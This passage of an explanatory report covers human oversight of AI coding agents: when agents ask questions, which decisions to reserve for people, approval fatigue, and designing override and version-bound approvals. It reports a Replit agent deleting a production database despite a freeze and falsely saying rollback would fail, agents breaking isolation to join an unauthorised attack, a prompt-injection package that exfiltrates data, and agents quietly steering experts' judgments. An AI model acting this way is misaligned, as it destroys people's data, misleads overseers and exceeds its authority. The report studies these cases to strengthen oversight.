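| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A's question first because it is urgent. Once C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The person should then answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A's and B's tasks are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone can't produce both orders.

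Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computing. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate it with a pairwise policy. They calculate the lowest expected cost of each task if it had the person to itself, *V*<sub>*i*</sub>, and of each pair of tasks if the two shared the person, *V*<sub>*ij*</sub>. The extra cost of sharing is

Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> = *V*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *V*<sub>*i*</sub> − *V*<sub>*j*</sub>

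Suppose two agents have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, only the person can help either of them, and neither has other work. The person should answer the more urgent question first. If the person is available half the time, the other agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2. The policy adds up the individual penalties and all the pairwise sharing penalties to estimate the future penalty for a set of tasks from any point on. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate penalty and estimated future penalty.

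On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. The policy had an 18% lower cost than always asking about the most urgent task, a 31% lower cost than asking in random order, and a 29% lower cost than having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

The advantage was much smaller when the person was always there. Always asking was then only 6.3% worse than the optimum, compared with 60.1% when the person was available a quarter of the time. A shop whose owner sits next to the developers can reasonably let its agents ask every time. Agents should search more when the owner is rarely available, because each answer they find leaves the owner free for another question.

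Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents choose suppliers in a scripted purchasing task. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with two other policies in one. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks. The agents made no errors, so the experiment tested the coordination and not how well agents search.

The model assumes that the person's answers and the successful searches are always right, and that an agent never acts on a guess. It also assumes that the person is available at random and answers at most one question per period, whereas a real owner is more likely to answer several in a row. The policy requires values for *p*, *α* and how often the person is available. When the researchers gave it wrong values, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10.3% higher.

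A small shop probably doesn't need to run the calculation. It can put all the agents' questions in one list instead of letting each agent interrupt the owner, and let agents keep working and withdraw any questions they answer themselves.

### Whether agents ask about the right things

The search-or-ask model assumes that the agent knows what information it is missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find out. Its 100 tasks were built from real freelance software jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another model, without limit. It then had to build the software without further contact.

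Questions made a large difference. Two models tried the tasks under three conditions, and the table shows how often their software passed all the acceptance tests:

| | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between no contact and full requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main test, passed 67% of tasks.

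The agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, they had fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The client answered only what each question covered, so an agent that never thought to ask about late refunds would not hear about them. An uncertainty threshold doesn't help here, because an agent isn't unsure about something it hasn't considered.

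Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases. An agent could catch some of these errors by repeating its understanding to the client before it starts to build.

The agents did much better when they could question the client only before coding. When they could also ask questions during development, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may confuse old assumptions with new answers as they revise the code, but didn't test this explanation.

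This is consistent with the advice to keep working while waiting, because Wang and colleagues' agents do only work that the missing answer can't affect, whereas the SWE-Clar agents could write code that the next answer made wrong. The refund agent can draft the layout of the refund screen before it knows the time limit for refunds, but it should wait for that limit before writing the code that accepts or rejects a request. If a later answer changes an assumption, the agent should update the written requirements and the tests along with the code.

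Li and colleagues told their agents to inspect the existing material first, then ask focused questions about what they had seen, preferably on one topic at a time. They also told the agents not to start with a general questionnaire or ask again about established facts. These instructions seem sensible, but the researchers didn't compare them with others. Their simulated client also never got tired or annoyed, so the benchmark can't measure how many questions a real owner would tolerate.

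### What a good request contains

A request should let the person decide without reading everything the agent has done. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, give an example that happens to concern a refund list. The written specification requires the list to have pages but doesn't say how to split them, and the existing code uses both methods. The agent stops and sends a request with roughly this content:

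- **Open question:** which paging method the refund list should use, with a reference to the clause that leaves it open.
- **Option 1:** page numbers, which the older order lists use.
- **Option 2:** continuing from the last entry, which the newer payment lists use and which stays correct when new refunds arrive.
- **Recommendation:** option 2, because the list changes mostly through new refunds.

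The responsible engineer answers in one line. The team saves the answer with the specification, so the next agent that has to split a list into pages finds it and doesn't ask again. The example is invented and the paper is conceptual, so neither shows how much time such requests save. The paging test suggested earlier might make this question unnecessary, but the same form of request works for questions that no test can settle.

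A stuck agent's request should contain different information. If the refund agent can't write to the folder of database scripts, it should name the folder and the error, say what it has tried and when it can resume, and ask for write access to that folder only. ImpasseBench suggests that the request form needs separate fields for saved changes, unfinished work and tests that haven't run, because agents most often leave these details incomplete.

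A request can also state what happens if nobody answers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks which order the customer means, offers a set of possible answers, and follows a default if nobody replies within a set time. As with the owner who is away for the weekend, the default should be reversible, such as option 2 on the agent's own branch. If the agent lacks authority to act, the only safe default is to do nothing, because the lack of a reply doesn't give it permission.

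Recorded answers also need a clear scope. The engineer's choice of paging method can guide every later list of the same kind, but the data owner's consent to a deletion should cover only that deletion, as it would in auto mode. A separate problem is that people may agree to such requests without reading them carefully.

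## Reserving decisions for people and making their approval count

A person can read only so many requests carefully, so a team should have a reason for each decision it keeps for people. The reason also affects what the person needs to see before deciding.

### Skill and legitimacy

On the refund task, four grounds could justify keeping a decision for a person:

| Ground | Decision it covers | What would remove the ground |
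|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the agents lack | Whether anyone still needs the old payment records | Giving the agents that knowledge |
| Irreversible harm | Deleting those records | A complete copy that the agents can't delete |
| Accountability | Releasing the new database structure | Nothing, though another person can take over the responsibility |
| Values | Who may authorise refunds | Nothing, though the owner can settle the question once for all later refunds |

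One reason to reserve a decision for a person is skill, which includes having information the agent lacks. The data owner may know that the accountant still uses the old records, and so be a better judge of whether to delete them. If someone gives the agent the same information, this reason for leaving the decision to the owner disappears. Skill favours the agent whenever the agent is wrong less often than the person.

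Giving a person the final say also doesn't guarantee that they add any skill. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw the predictions of an AI tool that did better than two-thirds of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with the predictions, apparently because they didn't know when to defer to the tool. They often overrode it even when it was confident. A team that reserves a decision for a person because of their skill should therefore check that the person and the agent together do better than the agent alone.

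Accountability and values concern legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to decide. The refund rule commits the owner's money, and the owner has to defend it to staff and customers. An agent might predict fraud better than the owner, but that wouldn't entitle it to set the rule, just as being better with money than a client doesn't entitle an accountant to spend the client's money. This reason for reserving decisions for people holds even if agents make fewer mistakes than people.

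An owner can legitimately set a $200 limit once and let software apply it to thousands of refunds, rather than decide each one personally. But the owner has to know they are setting a policy, and they don't know that if the limit is in a line of a pull request they didn't read.

Irreversible harm is a less straightforward reason to reserve a decision for a person, because people don't get better at spotting a mistake when it can't be repaired. Irreversibility is mainly a reason to add protections, such as keeping a backup or withholding a password from the agent, and to get consent beforehand from someone entitled to accept the loss. If that person's attention is the only protection, the organization depends on how well people notice danger in a request.

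### Who merges agents' work

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 finished pull requests from public GitHub projects that used five coding tools, recording which account made the first commit and which merged the change. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot's agent, while human accounts started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People merged nearly all the accepted changes in both groups. Automation authorised only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total.

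Software may not have made the decision even in those 54 merges. In 33 of them, a person had reviewed the change before a bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, but someone may have set up the repository to merge automatically once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan therefore caution that the log records who executed a merge, not who decided on it.

The same caution applies to merges that people executed, because a quick "looks good to me" and a thorough review look the same in the log. With OpenAI's tools, 76.5% of pull requests were merged with no recorded review, whereas 90.3% of Copilot's went through one. Part of this difference probably comes from the rules of the projects that chose each tool.

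Chung and Hassan separate endorsement, which is someone's clear acceptance of a particular change, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is in use. A team can be accountable for a change that nobody clearly endorsed.

Another limitation is that the study identifies agents by their accounts, so an agent that merges through a developer's account counts as a person. The true share of merges by agents could therefore be higher than 0.24%. More than nine in ten of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, and teams may have delegated more since then.

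Anthropic's economic researchers describe a similar division of labour in Claude Code, where people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That describes common practice well, but it would be a poor rule for choosing which decisions to reserve for people. The database structure is part of how to build refunds, so the rule would leave it to the agent, even though a mistake in it could damage every order.

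### What approval rates can't show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires showing them some.

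Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

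The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A person who clicks through requests is therefore a weak backup for the classifier, because people seem to tend to miss the same commands.

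Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier blocked about the same share throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, and those whose sessions produced many requests may have worked differently from the start. Fatigue is still the obvious explanation, but testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

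### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic designed the experiment, owns the classifier and benefits if customers trust it. The company says Team and Enterprise customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The testers had no systems of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a live database, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only missed harm, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless requests the testers or the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

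These objections affect the exact figures more than the conclusion about frequent requests. If developers working on their own systems caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to classify how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

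On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another default. Enterprise customers and developers using its API still had to switch auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most Claude apps on the same three plans would also default to auto mode within a week.

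Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his weblog that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely and that auto mode is a better solution. He also pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He called for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He described a project whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular package before running the tests. The package secretly sends out the user's data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

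The experiment tested only whether people notice one bad command among many ordinary ones. It doesn't show that they review plans or designs badly, since a plan arrives less often, explains its purpose and usually leaves time to think. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, but not that they reject the right ones. A user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste and accept one with a serious flaw. Measuring how well users judge plans would require an experiment with flawed plans, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't report one.

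### When experts adopt the agent's view

A person can follow an agent's work, discuss it and still let the agent settle the choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that an expert still makes the important decisions when an agent does the work. In the study behind it, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work with Claude Code on data about a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts, who were experienced in working out causes from data, had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

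Each analyst made four choices of method, each between two defensible options (listed in Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The choices included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating cost, and whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

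They chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method. An analyst who ignored the agent would match a coin flip half the time, whatever the analyst's own preferences. If the agent settled a share *f* of the decisions and had no influence on the rest, then

*f* + (1 − *f*) / 2 = 0.86, so *f* = 0.72.

The result is the same as if the agent had made nearly three-quarters of the choices. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then argued for the other side. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study, only 6% switched when the agent agreed with them.

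The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. In the main analysis, this difference could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. This suggests that whoever controls the early choices largely controls the outcome.

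The analysts' accounts mostly didn't reveal this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, adds that no analyst suspected the agent's position had been set in advance, and that those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

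Calling all this a failure would be too simple. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary, objects that following a sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's judgement. Every option was defensible, so following the agent was not an error. The agent may even have helped analysts avoid errors. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of another 11 who chose to work without an agent, although those 11 had less experience on average.

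The objection is convincing for decisions that a team reserves for people because of their skill, but much weaker for decisions reserved because of legitimacy. If the owner signs the refund rule because the agent argued for it first, the shop will treat the rule as the owner's considered policy when it mostly reflects the model's preference. That preference is also unlikely to vary randomly from shop to shop. When the researchers ran an agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

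The researchers told the agents to argue for one side, which probably made them more persuasive than usual. The study used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years of analysis experience or less. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The task was not software design, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often the shop's owner would follow the refund agent.

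### Fewer decisions, and earlier ones

Agents can easily produce more than people have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If the data owner has 20 minutes a day for the agents, they can spend 12 seconds on each of a hundred requests or five minutes on each of four. Rules, sandboxes and the classifier should therefore handle the small actions.

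Cutting the number of requests won't be enough, because testers missed many dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The request also has to show what the action will do, since the command alone may look harmless. A request is much harder to approve by habit if it states that the script will remove 41,000 payment records, that no copy exists and that the accounting program reads them every month. Wu and colleagues found that a report of a command's effects greatly helped a second model judge the command. Such a report seems likely to help people as much, though nobody has shown this yet.

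Making fewer requests also makes each one larger, and a large request can hide a dangerous detail. If the deletion is step 17 of a 20-step plan, the data owner may approve it along with the rest. Any irreversible action should therefore have its own request, even if it is part of a plan someone has already approved.

The best time to approve the larger decisions is before the agent starts work. Rejecting a plan wastes a few minutes rather than a finished feature, and people may accept a doubtful design because it already exists. In the experts' study, earlier choices did much to determine the analysts' recommendation. An owner who sees only the finished refund feature would likewise find most of the choices already made.

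The plan should therefore name the choices it contains. For example, "store refunds in a separate table, because one order can have several refunds" states a decision that "add refunds to the database" leaves out. Turner suggests using AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, to make an agent state such choices and explain why a competent person might choose differently.

Approval of a plan, like consent to a single action, covers only what is in the plan. The agent has to ask again if it later needs to change the orders table too, or if it edits a script that the data owner has already approved.

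### Evidence before the recommendation

In 77% of the decisions in the experts' study, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. It seldom explained why someone competent might prefer the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick reports that the researchers suggested agents could make the best case for every option or ask for the person's view first.

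For the refund rule, the shop could use this order:

1. The owner writes down which rule they favour and why.
2. The agent shows how many of last year's refunds each rule would have sent to a manager, and what the delays would have cost.
3. It gives the best argument for each rule.
4. It gives its own recommendation only if the owner asks for one.

The experiment didn't test this procedure, which may help only partly. The analysts who switched sides in 60% of cases had also formed a view before the agent contradicted them. But they had heard a case for only one option, so hearing both could make a difference.

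An agent has less reason to hold back its recommendation when it knows more than the person. The data owner may not be a database expert, and would probably choose a worse structure without the database agent's advice. The request to the data owner should start with the evidence, such as the results of running the script on a copy, and end with the recommendation. A request about paging can also include a recommendation, as in the earlier example, because the question is technical and a mistake is easy to correct.

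The person also needs a way to say that they can't judge. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI system, they gave that reply far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestion, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. An "I can't judge this" button is therefore worth having but won't be enough if the recommendation is already on the screen. The data owner should be able to send the request to someone else before seeing what the agent advises.

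### A second reviewer for the gravest decisions

For the most serious actions, such as deleting production data, the shop could require two people to approve. Suppose each reviews carefully and catches 90% of harmful deletions, and their errors are independent. One reviewer alone would miss 10%, and both together would miss 1%. But if the second sees that the first has approved, relaxes and catches only 30% of the harmful deletions the first missed, together they miss 7%. Each should therefore submit a decision before seeing the other's.

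Adding a second reviewer doesn't make up for careless reviewing. If each reviewer caught only 13.6% of the harm, as the testers did, the pair would still miss about 75%. The second reviewer should also know something the first doesn't. For example, an accountant is more likely than another developer to notice that the tax office may ask for the old records.

A second review also takes time. If one proposed deletion in 50 is harmful, the second careful reviewer prevents harm in 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.18% of cases. At $40 per review, that pays off only when a harmful deletion costs more than about $22,000. Losing the payment records could easily cost that much, but most database changes would not. Requiring two approvals will also stop more harmless deletions, which matters little if old records can wait another week.

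On the refund task, the reserved decisions could look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise refunds | The owner | The effects of each rule and the case for each, after writing down a first view |
| Releasing the new database structure | The data owner | The plan before work starts, then the results on a copy and the agent's recommendation |
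| Deleting old payment records | The data owner and the accountant, separately | Which records would go, who uses them and whether a tested copy exists |

The function name and the paging method are not in the table because the agents have the relevant evidence for both and the shop can easily reverse either choice. Asking people to approve them would only take attention away from the payment records.

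## Making human override work

Override is a person's power to stop, reverse or replace a decision that agents have made or are making. People need it because agents decide many things without approval, and an approved change may turn out to be wrong once customers use it. A written rule that the data owner may overrule the agents is of little use if the owner hears about a deletion a week later. The owner has to learn of the decision in time and be able to stop the work and undo its effects, and the agents then have to keep to the ruling.

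### In time to stop it

An override can prevent lasting harm only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

where *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time from the start of the action until nobody can repair its effects. Suppose the script for the new database structure takes 40 minutes on the live system. If an alert reaches the data owner after 5 minutes, the owner needs 15 to judge the problem and stopping takes 1, there is time to spare.

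Deleting the old payment records may take three seconds, so no alert is fast enough for a person to stop it. The shop has to lengthen *t*<sub>harm</sub> instead. The script could hide the records from the shop's programs and leave them to be erased 30 days later, a step that would require a password no agent has. An accountant who notices at the end of the month that the records are missing can then still object before they are erased.

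Stopping can do damage too. If someone kills the database script halfway, some orders may be in the new form and others in the old. The team can avoid this by splitting the change into steps that each leave the shop working: create the refunds table, copy existing refunds into it, switch the program over, and remove the old columns last. A stop then takes effect at the end of the current step. A deletion should instead stop immediately, because every further second may remove more records.

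The stop also has to reach everything working on the task. Closing the refund agent's session may not stop a database agent it started, or a scheduled job that will retry at 2 a.m. Withdrawing the agents' database password stops them all, whether or not they have read the owner's message.

### Undoing it, and keeping it undone

If the data owner rejects the new structure two days after its release, restoring the last backup would erase two days of orders. The owner instead needs a script that carries the new refunds back into the old structure, and the team should test it on a copy before the release. Undoing the deletion means restoring a copy that the agents couldn't reach. Someone should practise this beforehand too, since a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

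A ruling can also lose its effect when a new agent has no record of it. If the owner rejects the separate refunds table on Monday, a new agent may find the same problem on Tuesday and build the same table. The team should therefore save the ruling and its reason with the specification, like the answers to agents' questions. The ruling should name the outcome to prevent as well as the forbidden command, because an agent told only not to run the deletion script could still move the records to a folder that empties itself every night. Where possible, the team should also enforce the ruling with a limit that works even if an agent ignores the ruling.

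### A freeze that existed only in words

Fortune (2025) reports a case in which this last step was missing. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs software. The project was under a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

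The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back wouldn't work. He tried it himself and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records he could still restore. A person who wants to undo an agent's work therefore needs a way to check the backups without going through the agent.

The agent could disregard the freeze because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had the means to change the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the separation should prevent such deletions "categorically". If the separation works, an agent in development cannot reach the live data, even if it misreads or forgets an instruction.

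The account of the incident is based on Lemkin's posts and the company's statements. The agent's later explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

### Agreement creates no permission

A person's ruling within their area of authority outranks any number of agreeing agents. If the data owner rejects the refunds table, and five agents then re-examine the question and all favour the table, the rejection stands. Their agreement may be evidence that the owner is wrong, so they should be able to send the owner their reasons and any new facts, but they comply with the ruling until the owner changes it.

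The same holds where nobody has ruled yet. Agents can use a vote to choose only among options they are already permitted to take. If three agents each lack permission to delete payment records, a unanimous vote doesn't give it to them.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact with each other during a security evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised the attack, and METR describes agents joining it although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

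### An approval that lapses when the work changes

A person's ruling can also lose its effect by accident. Suppose the data owner approves the database script at noon, an agent corrects a small error in it at one o'clock, and the shop releases the script at two. The shop is then running a version the owner has not approved.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, tie each approval to one exact version. Every commit has an identifier computed from its contents, so even a one-letter edit produces a new identifier. The approval works like a receipt that records who approved what, for which target and version, how far the consent goes, when the person gave it and whether anyone has used it. It is valid only if all of these are true:

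- The approver is on the list of people trusted to approve.
- The target, such as the test system, is the one named in the receipt.
- The version is still the current one.
- The action falls within the approved scope.
- Nobody has used the receipt before.
- It hasn't expired, and no later event has voided it.

Approval for the test system doesn't extend to production, and approval of one version of a plan doesn't extend to the next. Likewise, evidence from the old version, such as passing tests, doesn't count for the new one.

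Pang and colleagues use the method at MewDesign, a company with an AI design product. Five automated processes plan changes, write them, review them, release them to a test system and update the records. Each one reads the current state from GitHub at every run rather than relying on another agent's summary, so a recorded ruling reaches all of them. Each also lacks certain powers. The planner can't approve its own plan, for instance, and none of the five may release anything to production.

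In one example, the planner recorded its plan for a change at 05:17. At 05:59, a person replied with the approval phrase and some other text, but the system didn't accept the reply because it requires exact wording. The exact reply came at 08:03. The approval for the test release came at 13:52, and by 14:16 the system had confirmed that the right version was running. At 14:59, a review led to a new version of the change, so the earlier approval and test evidence lapsed. The review process stopped when it found that the available test results belonged to an earlier state of the change.

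That is the paper's only case of this kind. An audit of 50 records from three days in July 2026 found five changes that had reached the point of requesting a test release. Three went ahead and two stopped. The audit shows that the method can run in a real company, but not how often it would miss an outdated approval, because nobody tried to get around the method or compared it with another way of working. All the authors work for MewDesign, and the main designer also carried out the audit.

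The paper is unusually frank about which of its controls a program enforces:

| Control | What upholds it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to a version | A program checks the approver and compares identifiers | The version could change between the check and the merge |
| Limits on each agent | Missing tools for some actions, written instructions for others | Some prohibitions are only text |
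| One agent at a time on each piece of work | Agents leave markers and respect each other's | Two agents can still start at the same moment |
| No production release by agents | People control the final merge and the release | Someone could take over a person's account |

The automation also writes to GitHub through a person's account, so the name on a comment doesn't reliably show whether a human wrote it. This is a serious gap if the same account can approve changes, because an agent could then write a valid approval. The shop should give its agents their own accounts and keep those accounts off the list of approvers.

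The receipt for a deletion should identify the exact records approved as well as the version of the code, because the script can stay the same while the records it matches change. If the data owner approves the deletion at noon, when the script would remove 41,000 records, and by two o'clock it would remove 43,000, the owner hasn't consented to the other 2,000.

### Keeping proposals apart from decisions

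Version-bound approval determines whether a person's consent still applies, but it gives less guidance on what happens when the person refuses, makes an exception or later changes their mind. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for this called Agentic Consensus. Agents may negotiate, but they don't settle anything by voting, and the result is only a proposal until an authorised person admits it.

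The design keeps a shared record of a project's commitments, such as "one order can have several refunds". Each commitment links to the code that implements it and the evidence for it. To change something, an agent submits a proposal stating the version it starts from, the commitments and code it would change, the evidence, anything still unresolved and any exceptions it requests. The human decision goes into a separate record, with the person's name and authority, the policy that applies and the reason. Changing the project's agreed state requires both the proposal and the decision record.

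On the refund task, the possible decisions would work like this:

| Decision | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The data owner accepts the refunds table | It becomes part of the agreed state |
| Waive | The owner accepts it without a full load test, until Friday | The missing test no longer blocks it, within that scope |
| Require an update | Another change has altered the orders table meanwhile | The proposal closes, and the agent has to start from the current version |
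| Reject | The owner wants to keep the existing tables | The proposal closes, and the agreed state stays as it was |
| Roll back | The owner admitted the table but now withdraws it | The earlier state returns, and the history stays |

The system records a rollback as a new decision and keeps the old one, so a later agent can see that the shop once adopted the table and why it gave the table up. The system then checks the evidence again, because a test of the withdrawn structure may not apply to the restored one.

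Wang and colleagues have built a working version called Consensus Control. In one recorded review of a change to a quiz game, the tests hadn't run, so the system disabled the approval button but left rejection and requests for changes available. This is sensible because a person should need less evidence to stop a change than to release it.

The records, waivers, rejections and rollbacks all work in the software. The automatic translation between commitments and code handles only one kind of edit, which replaces one Python import with another. A rollback changes only the system's own record. In the test, it left the working copy of the code unchanged, and the software doesn't control actions on outside repositories or live systems. If the data owner rolls back the refunds table in that record, somebody still has to run the script that restores the database.

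In August 2026, ten experienced developers and researchers tried the system for three days and also judged two written cases in three formats. In all 60 answers, they correctly refused to approve the faulty change, even when they had only plain excerpts from the sources, so the study gives no sign that the new format improves decisions. The cases may have been too easy. All ten participants agreed that the system made the evidence clearer than their usual coding tool did, but none agreed that it took less mental effort. Nobody tested whether people overrule agents sooner or more successfully with the system.

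### What European law requires

For some AI systems, the European Union's AI Act will make the ability to override a legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to this must be able to:

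- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, two competent people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

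*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The second covers systems connected with products such as medical devices and toys, when EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Systems already on the market by the date for their group must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

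A coding agent that adds refunds to an online shop doesn't appear to belong to either group. If the same agent built a program that screens job applicants, that program probably would. The shop can still use Article 14 as a partial checklist. The article requires a way to stop a system and reverse its output, but doesn't specify how agents should follow a ruling afterwards. Awareness of over-reliance is also a modest safeguard, since people may not notice how much an agent has swayed them, as in the experts' study.

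### Slower work and mistaken rulings

The objection that override slows work down applies mainly to approval, which holds up every change it covers. At MewDesign, the change described above took 8 hours and 59 minutes from plan to confirmed test release, including 3 hours and 56 minutes (44%) waiting for the two valid approvals. More than two hours passed between the reply with the wrong wording and the one that counted. A power to stop work delays nothing until someone uses it, except for the 30-day wait before erasing records, which mostly takes up storage space.

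A more serious objection is that the person may undo a sound decision. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports the criticism that people treat human oversight as a cure-all, although overseers don't always judge AI decisions well. The radiologists who overrode a better-performing tool are an example.

Whether human override is worthwhile depends largely on how much a mistaken override costs. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong and would cost $2,000 each. A person overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 4% of the right ones. That makes 30 justified overrides, which save $60,000, and 38 mistaken ones, so the person's overrides are wrong more often than right. If each mistaken override costs $100 because the work waits on its branch for a day, the 38 mistakes cost only $3,800. Override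 would lose money if each mistake cost more than about $1,580.

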